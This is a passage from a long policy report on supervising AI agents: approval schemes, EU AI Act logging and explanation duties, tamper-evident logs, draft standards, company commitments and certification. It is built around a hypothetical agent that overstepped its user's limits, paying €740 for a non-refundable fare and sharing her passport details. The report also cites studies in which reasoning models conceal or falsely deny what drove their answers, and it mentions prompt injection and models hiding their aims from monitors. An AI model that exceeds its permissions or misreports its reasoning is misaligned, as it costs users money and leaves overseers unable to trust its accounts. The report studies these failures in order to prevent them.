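The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The samples are small, but the finding matters to providers because a clearer summary can also make a wrong result more convincing.

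### Which form would have caught Ana's booking

Requiring approval before each action would have given Ana a good chance to stop the purchase. The agent would have waited while her screen showed a price more than twice her limit. The request would have worked best if it had placed her own words, "refundable" and "under €300", beside "non-refundable, €740". Even so, participants in Hossain and colleagues' study, who could see the instruction and full history, approved 7 to 10 of 40 requests whose fault was visible in the request itself. Ana would also have had to approve the email to her colleague and the transfer of her passport details, which could look like a normal part of booking a flight.

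Requiring approval only for costly or irreversible actions best suits the €740 payment, which was both. A single request at the end of the search is more likely to get her attention than the thirtieth in a row. However, under the same rule the agent might have treated the passport details as routine passenger data and sent them to the reseller without asking.

Live monitoring would have caught the mistake only if Ana had been watching in the seconds between the agent's choice of fare and the payment. If she had reviewed the record afterwards, she would have found the mistake only after paying for a non-refundable ticket, though the record might support a later claim.

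### Whether oversight defeats the purpose of an agent

People use agents to save time and attention, but supervising them takes both. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can undermine an agent's main value, its ability to work independently. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

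The objection holds against approving every action of a coding agent that asks hundreds of times in a session. The best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment required 33 seconds per approval, so 200 approvals would take nearly two hours. The objection is much weaker for everyday errands. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on average approving all 18 actions of their simulated day, and Ana's trip involved three actions that mattered.

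Some oversight saves time. Zhou and colleagues built a model to determine when an agent should pause for a check, balancing the time spent on checks against the time lost when an early error spoils later work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier checks. The benefit will shrink as agents make fewer mistakes. The model also measures errors only by the time needed to redo work, so using it alone would not make an agent pause before an irreversible payment.

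The usual reply to the objection is that people need to supervise only consequential actions. In Anthropic's data on almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a person who checked only those would leave the agent alone most of the time.

But the reply holds only if someone can identify the consequential actions in advance. Claude estimated Anthropic's figure from individual tool calls, without seeing the whole sequence, so the figure could not reveal harm that builds up over several steps, as in the auditor example. Yan also built a tool that sorts other tools by consequence, using their names and descriptions. If a user had prohibited one category, such as deletion, the sorting tool would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. The test set deliberately included difficult cases, but those are the cases where a user most needs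 correct sorting.

The consequences of an action also depend on the user. A rule that requires approval above €500 would have stopped Ana's €740 ticket but not a non-refundable one for €450, which would still have broken both of her conditions. A person can also answer the right question wrongly, as the group with the well-sorted requests showed.

The assumption is most reasonable for an agent with one job. The provider of a recruitment agent can require a person to approve every rejection. The need to review the agent's ranking is less obvious, although nobody may ever read the application in 90th place. The provider of a general assistant has to rely on broad categories or a model's judgement.

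Providers can depend less on correct sorting if they make more actions reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests checkpoints and a way to undo unwanted effects, so that people do not have to catch every problem beforehand. An assistant could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or, where the airline allows it, reserve a fare and pay later. Ana would then have had time to correct the booking and cancel the email, but the reseller would already have had the passport details.

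## Logs and the reconstruction of an agent's actions

Suppose that Ana notices the €740 charge a week later and asks the agent provider what happened. Whoever investigates needs to answer five questions about each of the agent's actions:

- Who authorised it, and within what limits?
- What information did the agent have at that point?
- Which tool did it call, and with what details?
- What changed as a result?
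- Which versions of the agent and the model were running?

The AI Act requires records that help to answer these questions, but only for high-risk agents.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

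The article prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events to log for the three purposes. These almost certainly include tool calls, which are the clearest sign that the agent has started to send rejections when it should only rank applicants.

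Engineers have begun to apply the article. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* page recommends logging each time the system runs, assigning unique identifiers to the datasets used to build the model, and keeping a run number that lets someone retrace how the model was made.

Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives the deployer the same duty. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

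Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a recruitment agent runs on its provider's servers and the employer sees only a dashboard, the provider has to keep the logs. If the agent runs on the employer's own servers, the employer has to keep them. Neither has to keep records that only the operator of a calendar tool holds, even if those records would explain why an applicant never received an interview invitation. The provider can ask for such records in its contracts with suppliers.

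Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. In Germany, for example, most contract claims expire only after three years. A company that deletes recruitment logs after exactly six months could also breach the Act, because it would have to show that this period suits the system's purpose.

These duties start with the other high-risk requirements, in December 2027 at the earliest.

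### Explanations for people affected by a decision

Logs serve companies and authorities, while Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right arises when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

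Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an employer might have to tell a rejected applicant that an agent ranked her 60th of 90, that the recruiter read only the first ten applications, and that years of experience counted most. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A raw log would not do that, and Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to see one, but the employer may need a log to work out what to explain.

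It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and a recital of the 2026 amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), describes the postponement as covering only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that section applies. The argument has some force, since Article 86 has little to apply to without Article 6, but it would leave the right formally in force for sixteen months with no effect.

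Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lawyers long disputed whether this was a right to an explanation. An adviser to the Court of Justice interpreted it to include the reasons for a particular result, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The Court ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how, and that providing a mathematical formula is not enough. Since this GDPR right mainly concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement, Article 86 adds most where a recruiter or loan officer makes the final choice.

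### Records for agents that are not high-risk

Ana's booking agent, an ordinary coding agent and most marketing agents fall outside Articles 12, 19, 26(6) and 86. Other laws still require some records:

- **Data protection.** A controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR and must document every personal data breach. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that people are generally entitled to know who actually received their data. If the agent provider is the controller, Ana can ask who has her passport details, and a provider with no record of the transfer could not answer.
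- **Cybersecurity.** From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software products to provide for the recording of relevant internal activity, such as access to data, where their risk assessment calls for it. Users can opt out. An agent that Ana installs on her computer would normally be such a product.
- **Payments and accounts.** A bank must be able to show that it authenticated and accurately recorded a disputed payment. Tax law requires businesses to keep invoices for several years, whether a clerk or an agent paid them.

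These laws would preserve some records of Ana's case, such as the payment and perhaps the reseller's name, but none clearly requires the provider to record the fares the agent compared or the version of the model that chose among them.

### A specimen log

A careful provider might record the payment for Ana's ticket as follows. In this example, she had saved her card with the agent and set no spending cap.

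| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 7c1e…a904 | Which entries belong to the same task |
| Entry and parent | Entry 14, following entry 13 | The order of events |
| Time | 9 June 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | When the agent acted |
| User | Account 58213 | For whom it acted |
| Instruction | "Book a refundable flight for under €300" | What Ana asked for |
| Permission | Saved card; no cap; no approval requested | What she had technically allowed |
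| Agent version | 5.3, with a hash of its standing instructions | Which software was running |
| Model version | Model name, dated version and settings | Which model produced the tool call |
| Input | Stored copy of the fare list; chosen fare labelled "non-refundable" | What information the model received |
| Tool call | Pay €740 to the airline for fare 22 | What the agent requested |
| Result | Payment accepted; booking reference issued | What changed |
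| Model's reasoning | "This fare offers the most convenient departure." | What the model wrote about its choice |
| Integrity | Hash of entry 13; provider's signature | Whether someone altered the record later |

A reader can answer the five questions fairly well from the entry. Ana asked for a refundable ticket under €300, the model received a fare list that conflicted with her request, and the software paid without asking her. Similar entries for the passport details and the email would show who received them.

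The log cannot show whether Ana understood that saving her card removed any limit, or what the reseller did with her passport details. It shows what the agent knew only in the sense of what text the model received. That text included the word "non-refundable", but the log does not show whether the word affected the model's choice.

An investigator can use the log to test some explanations. They could give the same model the same input a hundred times, then repeat the test with the fares in a different order. If the model often picks the €740 ticket in the first test and almost never in the second, the ticket's position on the list probably contributed to the original choice. The test requires the full input and the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. It also shows only a tendency, so it cannot prove what caused the choice on 9 June.

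### Why the model's own reasoning is weak evidence

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can omit what influenced the answer, though an investigator reading the log could easily mistake it for a record of causes. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so longer reasoning is not a sign of accuracy.

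Anthropic researchers found a similar mismatch in 2025 by examining the internal computations of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Models can misreport their reasoning even when asked about it more directly. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden extended the hint experiment by asking models to comment on anything unusual in the question. The models denied relying on hints that the tests showed they had used. An auditor who asks an agent why it bought a ticket may therefore get a plausible but false explanation.

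Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more difficulty hiding their aims when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Choosing a fare probably doesn't require this. Even so, if the model had written "the user wants a refundable ticket, but this one will do", that would be useful evidence that it had processed the condition. A harmless explanation such as "the most convenient departure" is much weaker evidence, because the model could have written it whatever the cause of its choice. Some model providers also pass on only a summary of the reasoning, which makes the record less direct.

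### Following one task through several companies

The trace ID in the specimen log links its entries. Engineers used such identifiers for web services before applying them to agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises this kind of monitoring, divides a trace into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model's response or a tool call. It has its own ID and usually records the ID of the span that led to it. Software can use these IDs to arrange the spans as a tree, with Ana's instruction at the top.

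OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for steps such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. They have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, which may differ. In early 2026, the project still labelled them as under development. The conventions leave out prompts, tool details and results unless a developer chooses to record them, because these may contain sensitive data. With the default settings, a trace could show that a payment tool ran at 14:02 but not that it paid €740.

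When one company's agent contacts another's, it can pass on the trace ID in a standard web header called "traceparent". For example, Ana's agent might ask a hotel company's agent for a room, and the hotel's agent might then query a booking system. If all three keep the same ID, an investigator can combine their logs into one sequence. The standard allows a company to start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, and companies have security reasons to do so. They can still link the two traces by recording the incoming ID next to their own.

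Anyone can copy a trace ID, so it does not prove that a request was authorised. The linked delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose could show that Ana had authorised the hotel request. An investigator would need the token to establish permission and the trace to establish the order of events.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Even complete logs can be hard to interpret. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, whose results Nugteren cites, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find it.

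| Study | What the model had to find | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The responsible agent | 53.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The exact step | 14.2% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | The place and type of each error | 11% |
| West and colleagues | The exact step, in automatically built systems | 47.5% |
| West and colleagues | The exact step, in hand-built systems | 29.3% |

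The first two figures come from different methods. Models were best at identifying the agent when they received the whole log at once, and best at identifying the step when they read it one entry at a time. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, with 841 errors across 148 traces, so a model had to find several errors in a typical trace.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used the same logs as Zhang and colleagues. The model was asked to propose a cause and a correction, then predict whether the task would have succeeded with that correction. This was roughly two to three times as accurate as the basic method at identifying the exact step where the task went wrong, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in how researchers had posed the question. All three studies used older models, and current ones probably do better.

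Automated attribution can help an investigator decide where to start reading, but it is poor evidence of fault, and a higher score would not settle who is to blame. The studies measure agreement with human labels, and Zhang and colleagues' experts were often unsure themselves. The definition of a decisive error also covers only steps in the log. In Ana's case, a model would probably pick the choice of fare 22, but a court might care more about the provider's decision, months earlier, to let the agent spend without a cap.

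### Making changes to a log detectable

A log is of little use in a dispute if its owner can rewrite it without detection. In the specimen log, every entry contains a hash of the entry before it, which does not prevent tampering but makes it detectable. If someone later changed "€740" to "€290" in entry 14, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 15.

But the provider controls the whole chain, so it could change entry 14 and recalculate every hash after it. To rule this out, it has to regularly leave a recent hash with someone else. EU law gives some of these arrangements special weight as evidence. Under the eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp shows the correct time and that the data attached to it has not changed. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption for the records in a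 qualified electronic ledger and their order.

Neither technique reveals whether an entry was false or missing from the start. If the provider's software never recorded the transfer to the reseller, the hash chain would still be intact.

### The draft logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to become the international standard for logging in AI systems. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). By June it had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, lists the German version at the same stage on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

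*Künstliche Intelligenz* (DIN, 2025) includes the table of contents of the 2025 draft. The draft covers log entries that arise from ordinary operation, such as a user's query, an unusual input or a software error, from automated monitoring, such as the detection of an attack or model drift, and from human oversight. It also separates required from recommended information and has rules on third-party access. Tool calls do not appear in any of the headings, so agent providers may have to fit their most important events into broader categories.

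A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, relies on the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and connects it to the AI Act. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, groups events by the purposes in Article 12. It also provides for continually reassessing which events to log, which suits agents whose tools change often. Smith explains that, of the two, only the European standard can create a presumption of compliance, so following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not be enough. Like most of the AI Act standards, prEN 18229-1 was still unfinished in October.

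### Full logs against privacy and trade secrets

The log that would best explain Ana's booking contains her travel plans, her passport number and her colleague's address. A clinical agent's log could contain a patient's full history. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because records used to hold an agent's operators accountable can become a form of surveillance.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act (Council of the EU text), so the Act's logging rules do not override that law. A provider must therefore have a reason for each item of personal data it logs and must delete the item when that reason no longer applies.

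Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, access based on a person's role, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. For Ana's agent, this could mean keeping the time, tool, payee and amount for several years, but deleting the content of messages after a few weeks unless someone complains. The log need not contain her passport number, because the entry "Passport file sent to reseller" is enough to answer the auditor's question. Replacing the number with an ordinary hash would protect it poorly, because a computer can hash every possible number until one matches.

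Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, but engineers can make the content deletable by storing it separately and chaining only randomised hashes of it. If the colleague asks the provider to erase her address, the provider can then delete the email and leave the chain intact. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure where it needs the data for legal claims.

A narrower problem is that logs can reveal trade secrets. An agent's standing instructions may represent months of work, and a competitor could learn a lot from a full trace. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that secrecy does not automatically justify refusing an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. The same approach would work for agent logs. A court-appointed expert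 could check whether the instructions required the agent to respect price limits, without publishing the rest.

### When the provider holds the evidence

The agent provider decides what its software records, stores those records and may lose money if they show a fault. It may be able to protect itself without falsifying anything, by leaving tool details out of the log, as OpenTelemetry's default settings do.

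Ana has some independent evidence. Her bank has a record of the payment, the airline has the booking, and her mailbox probably contains the email to her colleague. These records show what happened, but not what the agent had read beforehand or which version was running. She can also ask the provider for her personal data under the GDPR. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a customer of a Finnish bank could learn from the bank's logs when and why its staff had consulted his data. By analogy, Ana should be able to obtain at least the log entries on her passport details.

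A court can order a company to disclose evidence, but this doesn't help if nobody recorded the event. Giving users a copy of the record before any dispute arises would protect them better. The provider could send Ana a signed receipt after every task, listing her instruction, each tool call that affected someone else, and the versions in use. She could then compare the receipt with her bank statement and any log the provider later produces.

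## Industry standards, company commitments and certification

No law clearly obliges Ana's agent provider to send her a receipt after every task. The provider might still do so because a technical standard recommends it, because business customers insist on it, or because it has promised to. Such norms start out voluntary, but they can gain legal force in three ways.

### How a voluntary norm gains legal force

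A harmonised standard gets its legal effect from the AI Act. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, their joint committee JTC 21 drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft during the public enquiry. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published text against the Act and, if satisfied, has its reference published in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Authorities can still show that a provider broke the rules, but they have to find the evidence.

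A contract can turn almost any norm into a legal duty. A bank that buys a customer-service agent might require the seller to hold a certain certificate or to keep logs for two years. If the seller fails to do so, the bank can claim for breach of contract, even if the AI Act requires neither. The bank's customers normally cannot claim under that contract, because they are not parties to it.

Industry norms, including published standards, can also help a court in a negligence case decide what a careful company would have done, but they do not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings broadcast by radio. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers at the time, but a US appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can fall behind what is prudent. An agent provider therefore could not defend letting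 its agent use a saved card with no spending limit merely by showing that its competitors do the same.

### The European standards behind the AI Act

The first of these standards is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider governs its work, controls an AI system over its life cycle and keeps documents. It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act.

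The standard has changed rather little for agent providers so far, although CEN-CENELEC announced that it "changes everything". It covers a company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a recruitment agent that rejects suitable candidates. The standards that deal with the agent itself are still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Stage reached | What bears on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
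| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited in 2026 | General procedures for any high-risk system |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry from May 2026 | Misuse includes interaction with other AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry from May 2026 | Continual reassessment of which events to log |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 | Oversight while the system acts |
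| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry from May 2026 | Defines prompt injection |

Human oversight originally shared a draft standard with logging but now has its own draft, which DIN (2026) lists as new. Catalogue entries give planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the logging standard (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*). If these dates hold, providers of agents for the listed uses will have about eleven months to apply the cybersecurity standard and six to apply the logging standard before their duties begin in December 2027.

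CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) has providers identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, reduce the risk, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It requires them to set objective criteria for that last decision but does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Two providers of similar recruitment agents could therefore both follow the draft correctly and tolerate different rates of wrongful rejection.

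The draft also defines harm narrowly, as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. This follows the aims of the Act, but an agent with a payment tool typically fails by losing somebody's money. The provider of a high-risk credit agent that also pays invoices could probably follow the standard without studying how often the agent pays the wrong invoice, although a large enough loss might interfere with someone's right to property.

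The cybersecurity draft is more specific. It defines direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, where the instructions reach the agent through web pages and documents. But most of its measures deal with attacks on training data and models. One clause covers threats to generative AI, and none of the headings mentions tools or permissions. The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity.

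Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard for AI agents must address an agent's privileges in the architecture, using ordinary code outside the model to limit what the agent can reach. Security standards and AI standards could both omit this control, because an engineer may regard restricting an agent's credentials as conventional security, while the reason for doing it, that the model may obey instructions on a stranger's web page, is specific to AI.

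### Whether the standards will miss agents

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, concluded in a report quoted by Nannini and colleagues that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati, who make a similar criticism of the Act, are senior associates there, so the two criticisms are not independent.

Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that CEN and CENELEC have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge and that providers will have to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they look for risks.

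The drafts partly support both views. Their general terms cover agents. A provider that follows the risk-management draft must consider foreseeable misuse and test its system, with no exemption for systems that work in a loop. But neither that draft nor the cybersecurity draft has a clause on how to test whether an agent keeps to its spending limit. The standards are therefore likely to be vague about agents, leaving providers to decide how much testing is enough.

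The timetable makes this harder to correct. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then address enquiry comments in the next version. If someone commented in the summer of 2026 that a draft overlooks tool permissions, the gap may not be fixed until the second edition. Nannini and colleagues add that the main security research on agents arrived too late for the working drafts they examined.

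Even perfect standards would reach only part of the problem, since ordinary booking and coding agents are not high-risk.

### What non-binding frameworks ask for

Public bodies and experts elsewhere have written guidance specifically for agents of any risk tier. In December 2025, OWASP, a software security nonprofit, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It lists ways in which agents fail or come under attack, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, together with countermeasures. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that build or buy agents. In February 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which adapts a general US framework for AI risk to agents.

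That general framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In early 2026, NIST's work on agents was at an earlier stage. It asked the public how to secure agents, launched an initiative on agent standards, and proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority.

| Duty | Singapore | NIST (early 2026) | OWASP | Berkeley |
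|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Only the tools and data the task needs | Consultation on restricting agents' access | No more privileges or autonomy than the task needs | The same, with stricter controls for more autonomous agents |
| Identity | An identity for each agent, linked to someone responsible | Proposed project applying existing identity standards | Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Identifiers that make an agent traceable |
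| Oversight | Approval at important checkpoints, and checks that approval works | No separate rules for agents | Approval of high-impact actions | Defined points at which people intervene |
| Logging | Monitoring and logs after release | Part of the proposed identity project | Logs that resist tampering | Continuous monitoring and activity logs |
| Incident response | Ways to stop a malfunctioning agent | General guidance for all AI systems | Isolation and shutdown of rogue agents | Plans for shutdown, response and reporting |

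The three finished frameworks agree on most of the basics. OWASP's list is the most useful to an engineer because each entry starts from a particular failure. Singapore's framework is better suited to a manager deciding which tasks to give an agent. It also recommends that organisations check that human approval still works, which is sensible because people quickly stop reading approval requests.

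A provider that had followed any of the three frameworks would probably have protected Ana better. Her agent didn't need mailbox access to find a flight, and a €740 non-refundable payment is an obvious checkpoint. But none of the frameworks specifies how often an agent may exceed its permissions before it is unfit for sale, and no authority fines companies for ignoring them. Their legal effect depends on customers writing them into contracts and courts treating them as evidence of reasonable care. Their agreement matters in court because a provider would struggle to argue that spending limits for agents were an unknown precaution in 2026.

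### What AI companies promise

Many of these ideas appeared earlier in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. They proposed seven practices:

- assess whether an agent is suitable for the task
- limit its actions and require approval for some of them
- give it sensible default behaviour
- make its activity understandable to the user
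- monitor it automatically
- make its actions traceable to someone
- make sure that people can always interrupt it

OpenAI's paper also called for at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. It offered its practices for discussion, with open questions under each, and did not commit the company to adopting any of the practices. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, though it shows that the industry had identified the main safeguards before most consumer agents existed.

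Later promises concern particular products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask the user before making purchases or taking other consequential actions. It also said the agent would require the user to watch during some tasks, such as sending email, and would refuse others, such as bank transfers. Google announced in December 2025 that the agent in its Chrome browser would ask the user before paying for something or sending a message.

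Anthropic published a framework for trustworthy agents in August 2025. Its principles are human control, transparency, alignment with what users expect, privacy and security. As an example of human control, Anthropic cited Claude Code, which could read files by default but had to ask before changing anything. In 2026, an automated check replaced that manual approval as the default.

The change may well have made users safer, since people in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. But it also shows that customers can place little reliance on a policy of this kind, because a company can replace a safeguard without anyone's agreement, whether for good reasons or to save money.

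However, companies' public promises can have legal effects. Under the EU's directive on digital content and services, a trader's public statements help determine what a consumer may reasonably expect from the product. If a provider advertises that its agent always asks before buying, but it buys without asking, the product may not conform to the contract. A company that publicly claims to follow a code of conduct and breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it may also be misleading consumers. A general aim such as "keeping humans in control" is much harder to enforce than a specific promise, such as one to show a confirmation screen.

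### What the terms of service place on users

In contrast to the advertising, Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for their instructions and for what the service did on their behalf, which the terms called "Actions". Anthropic also warned that these actions might contain errors or differ from what the user intended, and told users not to rely on them without checking.

If Ana's provider used similar wording, it would argue that she was responsible for the €740 ticket from the moment she typed her request. But she cannot check a purchase that the agent completes before she sees it. A duty to verify makes sense for a draft email or a research summary, but for a payment it works only if the product pauses before paying, and the provider decides whether it does.

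Limits on compensation matter as much as the clauses on responsibility. OpenAI's terms for US consumers have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 under such a clause, well below the price of Ana's ticket.

European consumers have more protection. Under Directive 93/13/EEC, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A clause that makes Ana responsible for instructions she gave is probably fair, but a clause that makes her responsible for every action of software she cannot inspect, including actions that contradict her instructions, is much easier to challenge. The terms also cannot take away the rights of her colleague, who never accepted them.

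### What developers disclose about safety

Buyers need evidence of how agents behave to compare them, but developers publish little of it. The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers eight kinds of safety information for each of its 30 agents. For 135 of the 240 entries, the researchers found nothing public.

The AI Agent Index gave companies four weeks to correct its entries, according to its *Further Details*. Only 23% had responded by publication, and four companies made substantive comments. The researchers used a language model to look for mistakes in the entries, then checked its suggestions and the sources by hand.

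| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Published a safety and evaluation document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Disclosed no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Showed no evidence of testing by an independent third party | 23 |

The first figure comes from the University of Cambridge, and *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), a blog summary of the Index, reports the other two.

The AI Agent Index counted 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, at least nine of which had no safety document of their own. It rates autonomy from 1, where the user directs each step, to 5, where the user only observes. Browser agents were rated 4 or 5. Business agents were rated 1 or 2 while a customer was designing them, but 3 to 5 once in use. Leon Staufer, who led the work, told Free Malaysia Today (*Crucial safety info missing on AI agents*, 2026) that agents had become much more autonomous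 without any increase in safety information.

Despite these figures, the 25 agents may still have been tested. Some developers may share results with business customers under confidentiality agreements, and some may have published more since December 2025. But a private user still has no test results to compare. She also cannot rely fully on the safety report for the underlying model, because the agent provider chose the tools, permissions and confirmation screens, and the model provider may have tested none of them.

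### What a certificate tests

Certification could fill part of this gap, because an outsider examines the company and the buyer sees the result. How much the buyer learns depends on what the outsider examined.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI can use it. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. The certificate covers this management system, and the auditor does not have to test how an agent carries out a task such as booking a flight.

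An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European version of the standard was still a draft, with publication planned for January 2028, and EN 18286 already covers quality management for the Act's purposes. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own business, but the European risk-management draft expressly excludes those risks and covers only risks to people.

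AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the company's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or issue tool calls it should not. The certificate lasts a year and requires technical tests at least every quarter.

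Such tests would be more informative to Ana than a management audit, but they cover only a sample of situations. An agent could refuse every forbidden tool call in the test and still choose a non-refundable fare, because it is allowed to pay airlines. A business customer may also connect tools or grant permissions that the testers never tried, and the provider may change the model a week after the test. Like ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 has no special status under the AI Act.

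An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test strictly that an ordinary certification company lacks. But the start-up also gains when more companies obtain certificates, and a standard that most applicants fail would not sell. Published pass rates and claims figures would help outsiders judge which incentive is stronger.

### Industry's knowledge and its interests

Companies dominate much of this work because they see how agents fail in millions of real sessions and control the software in which any safeguard has to run. Engineers at Cloudflare, Google and other companies designed the signing and payment protocols that let others verify an agent. A committee of officials could hardly have done so as quickly. Anthropic's analysis of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents used data that outsiders do not have.

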